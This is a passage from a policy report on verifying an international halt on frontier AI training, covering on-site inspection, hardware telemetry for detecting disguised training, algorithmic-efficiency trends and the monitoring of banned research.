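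Those numbers are manageable, but they assume that a check never mistakes training for inference and that the owner can't predict where the next check will be. False alarms are a problem too. If one check in a hundred wrongly reports training, 3,700 checks will produce about 37 false alarms and only three real ones.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described and followed the rules. They also have to confirm that nothing undeclared is going on, either in the spare capacity of known sites or at hidden ones. The paper is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, and it covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

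1. Security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip does
2. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
3. Analog sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work
4. Whistleblower programs
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

Each layer is meant to verify an agreement by itself once fully built, so an owner would have to defeat all six to cheat. For now, though, Baker and colleagues think owners could probably get around the first three, which still need a lot of research and testing.

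### Rerunning declared work

The owner declares which model each server is running and records the random numbers the software uses to choose each word. Taps on the server's cables record everything that goes in and out. Inspectors pick some of these exchanges at random, run the same inputs through the declared model on a separate cluster, and compare the results. A server that was secretly running a different model would produce different outputs.

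Inspectors also add up the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken and subtract them from the chip-hours the site had available. The remainder is the most the owner could have used for something else. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It requires a cluster that both sides trust to keep the owner's models and data secret, which they consider difficult to achieve.

Reruns don't match perfectly even when the owner is honest. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding slightly and so change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches, and an owner could use that tolerance to hide information in a server's outputs.

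Researchers have tested this method mainly as a defense against the theft of model weights, in which a thief hides the same kind of message in the model's outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with about 30 billion weights. The checks left a thief able to use less than 0.5% of the information in the outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. With that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

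A patient thief might still keep mismatches within the normal range. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines weak evidence from many responses instead of judging each word separately. Its method keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long monitoring lasts. This guarantee holds only if mismatches that occur without theft look the same in everyday use as they did during calibration.

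### Recognizing training from power and current

Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. They used the readings to build a program that distinguishes training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the program. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises when they were new to it.

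The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. At a site where 1,000 of 100,000 chips were secretly training, checking every chip once would produce about 3,000 false alarms and 1,000 real ones. Repeating the checks would help only if the same harmless jobs didn't keep triggering false alarms.

These readings also pass through software that the chip's owner controls. A cloud company can use them to watch its customers, who can't change the readings, but a government that doesn't trust the owner would need additional hardware to stop the owner from faking them.

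Inspectors can avoid that problem by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The weight update was especially easy to recognize because the chip mostly waits for memory during that step, so its current briefly drops.

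Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It detected the fourth, which spread small updates thinly among ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in current raised this to at least 98%.

Both programs learned from examples of training, so they could miss training disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used a program that learned only what declared work looks like and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including five types of disguised training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically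 within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, monitoring 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor only a sample of the chips or wait for stronger evidence before acting. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so a harmless calculation that the owner forgot to declare would trigger one too.

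The monitor's main weak point is the recordings it learns from. If inspectors leave out some kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, so they at least know that something is wrong. If the owner runs training during the recordings, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted work and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors control the recording sessions, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training.

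The experiment used one chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights. A company that serves dozens of models under changing demand would need many more recordings, and nobody has tested how well the method works under those conditions.

### What a meter on the whole building can show

A meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could detect training's once-a-second rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or parts of the network slow down, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch changes. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter needs to take only two readings per second.

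Only one of the eight disguises, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, defeated the method. Even against this disguise, a full day of readings caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required two to nearly four times as much computation to get the same result.

These power readings came from a simulation in which the training run accounted for about 90% of the peak power of the site's AI work. The simulated background included several smaller training jobs that the method was supposed to ignore. The result suggests that inspectors could notice a whole data center switching to training, but it isn't evidence that they could notice 1% of it being diverted.

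Inspectors might also use a site's power draw to estimate how much it computed, since every operation takes energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how exact such an estimate could be. The estimate is difficult because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of differences in the values the chip was multiplying.

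An owner could do the declared work near the bottom of that range while inspectors had to allow for the top, and spend the difference on hidden work. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the energy left over could pay for hidden work equal to this share of capacity:

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

Here 0.51 picojoules is the least energy the researchers found a hidden operation could use, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses apart from its calculations. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where the formula gives 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.) In a real test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

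Inspectors could lower the 116% to 34% by rerunning the declared work and measuring the energy it uses themselves. The figure drops to 5.9% if they can also assume that any hidden work resembles real AI calculations and that the chip never cools enough to reach its lowest idle power. But the reruns help only if inspectors know the chip's clock speed, and no method for measuring it independently is ready for use.

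Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data center. If the 5.9% also applied to a site of 100,000 H100s, the unexplained part could be about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, or 180 times the MIRI ceiling. Power measurements are therefore much more useful for recognizing training than for ruling out hidden computation.

### Limits on communication

Inspectors could limit how fast larger groups of chips can send each other data, instead of disconnecting every server. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a group of 128 chips has fast links inside it and a slow link to everything else. They think governments could do this with small changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had physical access. The inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

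A limit of 100 kilobytes per second for each rack of about a hundred chips would still leave room for ordinary text. But sending a 10-gigabyte weight update would take more than a day, and a frontier training run needs at least thousands of updates, one after another. Compressing updates and sending them less often would reduce the slowdown, as it would with disconnected servers.

A group of 128 H100s could reach the MIRI ceiling by itself in about seven and a half months. Communication limits are therefore more effective against frontier-sized runs than against runs just above the ceiling. They are also less effective against reinforcement learning, because the servers that generate attempts at tasks have little need to exchange data with each other.

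### Filling and wiping memory

A chip can't store a hidden model if its memory is already full. Inspectors could work out how much memory the declared model needs and have the owner fill the rest with random-looking data. The data would come from a starting number that the inspectors choose, and generating it would take some time. Inspectors would then ask for a few pieces at short notice. A chip that had deleted the data would have to generate it again and would reply too late.

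A memory wipe applies the same test to nearly all of the memory at once, which erases its contents. The owner then reloads the declared model through a fast connection that accepts only approved files. Repeating this every few minutes would stop a hidden model from staying on the server for long.

Both tests have to cover almost all the memory. A rack of a hundred chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, so a one-gigabyte model could be hidden in 0.005% of it. Servers also contain drives, ordinary memory and small areas reserved for firmware, and inspectors may not know about all of them.

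*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines similar tests for cases where inspectors trust neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The researchers gave chips puzzles that occupy different parts of the hardware and timed the replies. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy with something else, though they describe the results as indications, not proof. Some of the puzzles use a lot of power, and they take up capacity that the chip could otherwise use to serve customers.

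### What would slow reinforcement learning

The hardest case for inspectors is an owner with a large monitored site and a small hidden one. If 5% of the owner's chips were hidden, which the search for existing chips might not rule out, those chips could calculate the weight updates while the monitored ones generated attempts at training tasks, disguised as normal inference. The monitored site would need spare computation, a recent copy of the model in memory, and a way to get the attempts to the hidden site. Inspectors could probably make current training methods impractical by removing any one of these.

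To take away the spare computation, inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the site's computation or memory. The remaining 5% would at most roughly double what the owner had already hidden. Kimpson and colleagues calculated a remainder of 5.9%, which is slightly too high, and they estimate that a trusted reading of the chip's idle power would lower it to 3%. Both figures are for single A100s, though, and depend on clock measurements that inspectors can't yet make.

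Keeping the model out of memory would require wiping the servers every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, even a small three-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to arrive, so the next wipe would always come first. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated wiping a working rack this often.

To stop the attempts from getting out, inspectors would have to keep hidden messages below 0.01% of the output, so that at most one attempt in 10,000 could leave. Developers can discard many attempts because most teach the model little, but results already start to suffer when they keep only about one in sixteen. The closest test, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, limited hidden messages to less than 0.5% of the output, an upper bound 50 times too high.

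Meeting one of these conditions might delay frontier training for a year or more, until developers found ways around it. The delay could be much shorter if AI systems were already doing most of the research. The 95% condition also wouldn't enforce the limits in the MIRI draft, because five percent of a 100,000-chip site can perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, or 60 times the draft's ceiling.

### What governments could install now

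*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical readiness of 20 mechanisms, from those governments could use today to those that are still speculative. The table combines some of these ratings with assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Works with existing chips? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Yes, now | Coverage of chips that owners run themselves |
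| Power meter for the building | Yes, now, for rough checks | Error rates from real sites |
| Recognizing training from sensors | Yes, now, if the owner cooperates | Reliability against disguises, tamper-proof equipment |
| Reruns of declared work | Yes | Trusted clusters, better matching of outputs |
| Network taps | Yes, in simpler versions | Software to analyze the traffic; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
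| Meters built into the chips | Mostly no | A working prototype, then new chips |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, now | Agreement on access and protection for staff |

Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. H100s already contain counters that track operations and memory use, but these are for finding software faults, and an owner could interfere with them. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most important to a treaty are the least mature.

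Scher and Thiergart describe a possible middle course for existing chips. Inspectors could attach a secure processor to a chip, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip can communicate with. They think one version could be ready in less than two years.

Until then, inspectors would have to do much of the work in person. They could compare a site's cables with the declared layout, check the seals on meters and probes, and supervise the recordings used to train monitoring programs. The cameras that detect missing chips would also show anyone carrying drives in or out. Inspectors and cameras can protect the sensors that provide evidence of what a chip is calculating, though they can't see the calculation themselves. Governments would worry about what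 else foreign inspectors might learn.

Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret training run on 100,000 chips would involve a large team, any of whom might talk. Diverting 1% of those chips would involve about 125 servers, which a few trusted engineers could probably manage.

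## How better algorithms wear down a training limit

Inspectors could catch every training run above a legal limit on computation and still miss a dangerous model if developers learn to train one below the limit. Such savings are common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho uses comparisons like this to estimate that the computation needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold each year.

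Better algorithms also get more out of chips that are already installed, so *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares a fixed fleet with improving algorithms to a larger fleet without them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 15 million H100-equivalents can do after one year what would have taken 45 million, and after two years what would have taken 135 million. The real stock roughly tripled in 2025. On this estimate, if chip production stopped, better algorithms would still increase the fleet's effective capacity about as fast as the stock grew that year.

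### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous model needs *R* times the computation that the law permits, and better methods divide that need by *g* each year. After *t* years the model needs *R*/*g*ᵗ times the limit. The limit stops working when this number reaches 1, which happens after

*t* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*) years

The table applies the formula to three rates that researchers have estimated. The first and third rows use the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

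| A dangerous model needs | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 times the limit (one reference run) | 5.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 60,000 times the limit (the whole stock for 120 days) | 10 years | 6.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000 times the limit, with ln(*g*) cut to a tenth | 63 years | 39 years | 17 years |

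Because of the logarithm, a stricter limit adds less time than one might expect. Lowering it tenfold adds 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, 1.3 years at 6×, and less than seven months at 60×. Slowing the research helps much more, since halving ln(*g*) doubles the time for any *R*.

The last row assumes that restrictions on research cut ln(*g*) to a tenth on the first day and keep it there. A sixfold yearly gain would then become a gain of about 20% a year. Nobody has measured whether restrictions could do this. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminalizing frontier research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it describes effort rather than the speed of progress. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of the effort would probably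 slow progress by less than 90%. If progress rose with the square root of effort, a tenfold cut would leave about a third of the speed. At 6× a year, the limit would then last 12 years instead of 39.

*The Closing Window* warns that as compute requirements fall, small unmonitored clusters eventually become dangerous too. The largest cluster that escapes registration under the MIRI draft, 16 H100s, can perform a fifth of the computation allowed by the main ceiling in a year. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, that cluster would become dangerous only about a year and a half after the ceiling failed. At 60× a year, it would take about five months.

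### Where the rates come from

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. Larger models and more training data both improve prediction. The paper fitted an equation in which each passing year also multiplies the effective size of the model and the data by constant factors. From those factors, it calculated that the computation needed for a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

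The study's equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now says is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The study also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models.

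Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6× by a different route. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, then related each model's capability score *C* to its training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is how much the score rises with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation developers need to reach the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers found *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297, which gives a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

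The estimate of *k* rests on only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models alone would give an estimate of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone would give 20×. The equation attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods when extra computation seems to help less. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1× to 50× a year.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), also by Scher. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by their average score on ten tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them. On the median line, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose himself, gave about 60-fold.

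Single models can move these lines a lot. One line falls 30,000-fold a year, and another rests on two models released a month apart. A commenter suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. Without them, Scher got 44-fold for the weighted average and the same 16-fold for the median. The commenter then withdrew that objection. The results are still uncertain because developers increasingly train for the tests, and recent models often do a lot of extra inference, which the method doesn't count. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

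Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the high estimates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests, and took about a tenth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall roughly 40-fold a year, although one pair of models can't establish a trend.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 3× figure measures text prediction from pre-training alone, whereas the 60× figure uses practical tests and includes much of the recent progress in post-training. Ho's best guess for all of training is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, a model that now needs 1,000 times the compute the limit allows could be trained within it in about three years, though anything from under two years to ten is plausible.

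### Catching up and getting there first

The 60× figure describes how quickly developers catch up with a capability that another developer has already reached. They know the capability is possible, they may have read how the first company achieved it, and they can use its model as a teacher through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training computation.

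This doesn't work for a capability that no model has yet, because there is no teacher to imitate. Progress at the frontier might still continue at a little over half its earlier speed if training computation stopped growing. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year on the researchers' scale, and better methods alone would have contributed around 0.3. The range for that contribution is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5.

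*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes even more of the frontier's progress to computation. Training computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods that all developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Better methods had their largest effects below the frontier.

The slower rates are therefore more relevant to a training limit meant to prevent the first superintelligence, and 1.7 years is probably too pessimistic. The faster rates apply to abilities that existing models already have. They would also apply to superintelligence once anyone had trained it, because others could then learn from the model or its methods. At 20× a year, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.9 × 10²³ within a year. Sixteen H100s can perform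 about that much in the following year.

Average rates also hide sudden jumps. The "Secret Sauce" study found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. If the most efficient developer's methods leaked, a much less efficient one could gain 3.7 years of ordinary progress at once if algorithms improve 3× a year, or 2.3 years if they improve 6× a year. Some advances also make qualitatively new abilities possible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and a steady yearly rate can't predict these.

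### Would a halt on large runs slow the algorithms?

Researchers need computation to test new methods, so a training limit might slow the algorithmic progress that wears it down. How much the limit slows that progress depends on how large the experiments have to be.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates from the original papers how much computation each took to develop. Eight H100s would have been enough hardware to develop about half of them. A total of around 10²¹ FLOP for each, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have been enough for about half.

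The list includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilization could perform in three and a half hours. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation, often because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics. Testing some of these still takes many chips, but only for a short time.

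Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft's limits are looser than the caps he considered, since nobody has to report a run below 10²² FLOP. A training limit also restricts the size of each run but not the number of runs. If OpenAI kept 5% of its chips for capabilities research, as it could under the AI Futures Project's minimum-share rule, it could run about 3,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP a day.

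But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. His totals leave out most failed attempts, many later tests at larger scale, and whatever closed companies kept secret. The computation used to develop each improvement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that took almost none. If the trend continues, a typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by 2028, and caps would then have more effect. Researchers might respond by using computation more carefully or looking for methods that suit small runs.

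Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, are more hopeful about limits on computation. They replaced the modern parts of small language models with older ones and measured how much more computation the older versions needed. Together, the modern parts reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. When other researchers' estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested were added, the total was still less than a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study had implied a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

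Gundlach and colleagues think most of the gap comes from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time, to transformers. It cut the compute needed by a factor of 8 in a small comparison, 29 in a larger one and, by extrapolation, about 350 at the scale of 2023. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

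If these results hold, much of what looked like steady invention came from companies using a few good ideas in ever larger runs, which a halt would prevent. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5× a year. At this rate, a model that needs 1,000 times the limit could not be trained within it for about 16 years. This is a very long extrapolation, however. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale that the conclusion concerns.

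The transformer also shows how Barnett and Gundlach's group can both be right. Inventing it took little compute, but its largest benefits came in large runs. Researchers under a limit could keep having such ideas, but they would have more trouble telling which were valuable. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in larger ones.

This protection is limited because a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP still allows large experiments. That is more than 70 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at 350-fold. Someone training just below the ceiling would probably notice an improvement like that, though the draft would allow them to use only approved methods. And an idea that works only above the ceiling doesn't help anyone train a dangerous model below it.

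Better data is another reason not to rely on a halt. Ho thinks better data explains a large share of past progress, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Companies can generate training data with inference, which would stay legal under a halt on training. A halt on large runs would probably still slow algorithmic progress, but these results don't justify planning on a tenfold slowdown from the halt alone, since even a hundredfold gain is nearly half of a 22,000-fold one on a logarithmic scale.

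### If AI systems do the research

The formula assumes that *g* stays constant, but *g* could rise if AI systems took over the research. Suppose methods initially improve at 3× a year, and ln(*g*) doubles every year. A limit that would have lasted 6.3 years with constant *g* would then last about 2.4 years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether such an acceleration could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires AI systems to learn to do more research tasks and to do each task with less computation. If they only learned more tasks, developers would have to spread the same chips over more and more work, and if they only became more efficient, the tasks that still needed people would hold up the rest.

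Tadepalli estimated how many times the range of tasks and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above 1, because each round of research then produces more than enough improvement to sustain the next. His estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress, which determines how long a training limit lasts, is therefore also the largest source of uncertainty about whether automated research would shorten that time.

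Tadepalli counts only the chips that run the automated researchers and leaves out the computation for experiments and training runs, which is the main point of dispute. Ho expects this computation to be a strong bottleneck. Many earlier estimates attributed to research effort gains that may have come from larger training runs, and more researchers can't replace those runs if the chips aren't available. Ho still gives about a 15% chance to an improvement as extreme as 100,000-fold in a single year. Automated researchers might find methods that people have missed, or they might mostly improve the training data, which may need fewer large runs.

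Scher says there is no public answer to how far computation limits frontier research. A training limit should weaken the feedback loop more than a production halt would, because developers couldn't use large runs to train better automated researchers. But they could still use the automated researchers they already had.

### Training across many small clusters

A developer could also avoid a limit on individual clusters by spreading one training run over many of them. In methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps instead of sharing updates at every step. The sites can then exchange their accumulated changes over ordinary internet connections, average them, and continue training.

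In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way on machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of the MIRI ceiling. Prime Intellect reported that the chips were still computing 83% of the time when the sites were on different continents. The result is old by the field's standards, so governments should treat it as a minimum for what is possible.

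Under the MIRI draft, five unregistered clusters of 16 H100s could together exceed the main ceiling in a year. With losses like Prime Intellect's, it would take six. The chips would cost $2.5 million to $3 million at 2025 prices.

**A memory ceiling** is the first response *The Closing Window* suggests. It works because each site has to hold a whole copy of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a cluster that size could train a model of around 80 billion weights. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would need more than eight times as much memory. Developers could get around the ceiling by moving some of the data to ordinary server memory, so it would have to cover that too. They could also divide the model among sites, but then the sites would have to exchange data at every step. The ceiling also gets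 weaker as small models improve.

Governments could also lower the registration threshold to eight H100s, though this would be harder to enforce. The same training run would then need twice as many sites, each with half the memory.

*The Closing Window* also proposes that internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though it concedes that competent adversaries might avoid detection. The traffic could look ordinary. A site that sent 80 gigabytes of changes twice a day would use about 15 megabits per second on average, comparable to a high-quality video stream. Providers would have to notice that several sites kept exchanging similar amounts of data, and the owners could disguise this by changing the routes and the timing. The remaining option is to have intelligence agencies look for the people involved.

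Someone who owns no chips could rent them and split a training run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of it. Ansari notes that programs for recognizing training become less accurate when a run is split this way. To catch the customer, the companies would have to share information about who was renting from them.

Distributed training matters more as algorithms improve. Training a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP would take 5,000 unregistered clusters a full year, and assembling that many without anyone noticing would be very hard. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, then after just under four years, five clusters could train an equivalent model in the same time.

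## Verifying that research on better algorithms has stopped

If algorithms keep improving at anything like their recent pace, a training limit will stop working within years, and a cap on computation probably won't slow the improvement enough. A halt meant to last decades on existing chips therefore also needs a research restriction, which would ban or require a licence for work that would make AI more capable or the halt harder to verify.

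Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After four years it would be about a fifth of an H100, roughly the speed of a top gaming card, and governments would have to start monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

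They also worry about sudden jumps in progress and about approaches unrelated to today's deep learning, which might need far fewer chips than any of the limits are based on.

### What the ban would cover

The MIRI draft restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs. It also restricts distributed training methods that would work outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

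A Research Controls division would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would have to monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to prevent. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so that a country couldn't host one part of a project and deny responsibility for the rest.

Research on algorithms is much harder to observe than chips. A data center needs power, cooling and a building, whereas a new training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can remember. Experiments do need chips, but eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the improvements that Barnett cataloged, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors would therefore have to establish that nobody, anywhere, is doing research that requires only equipment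 they may legally own, which is harder than establishing what a known machine in a data center is doing.

Scher points to two facts that make verification easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips than they can easily hide. Also, few people can do this research.

### How many people could do the research

Scher and colleagues collected rough numbers for several groups.

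| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People whom the head of Amazon's AGI lab would trust to build a frontier model with a huge budget | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

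The figure of 5,000 comes from adding up the contributors listed for six models, 2,708 in total, and nearly doubling that number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development.

He speculates that criminalizing the research would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. This estimate assumes that most people and companies would obey the law and that investors would leave. It also depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

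The estimate implies that, out of 5,000 researchers, the equivalent of 50 to 500 would still be working full-time. If they were scattered around the world without large clusters, they probably wouldn't get very far. But a government could put 150 of the best in one building, and they wouldn't fear prosecution because their own government would be breaking the agreement. So the estimate is much more reassuring about companies and individuals than about states.

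Scher considers three kinds of violator. Secret state programs are good at security and may have hidden data centers, and inspectors may not know they exist. Established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are the most skilled at AI development, but they mostly obey the law and inspectors know where to find them. Independent researchers, such as academics who oppose the ban on principle, have few resources and would probably make progress slowly unless they found a new approach.

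Paying AI researchers to do other work could also help. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 AI researchers even $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, about 2% of the estimated revenue lost by switching off every installed chip.

### The 28 mechanisms

Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, make violations less likely but don't detect any.

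| Target | Number | Strongest measures | What they would detect | What they would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering | Large teams, suspicious hiring or chip rentals | Small, loyal teams | Governments could start now |
| Known organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors | Banned work on company systems | Work on private devices or at other sites | Auditors soon; code review needs development |
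| Registered clusters | 5 | Review of training for new methods | New methods in declared runs | Anything on hidden clusters | Needs proof that the declared code is what ran |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Security and secrecy | Nothing, since they only prevent | Whatever has already leaked | Could start now, but weak against states |

### Finding secret projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at exposing secret projects. He models rewards for whistleblowers on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That money comes from companies that broke the law. A government running a secret AI program is unlikely to pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. The MIRI draft would also offer informants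 and their families asylum, and would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting.

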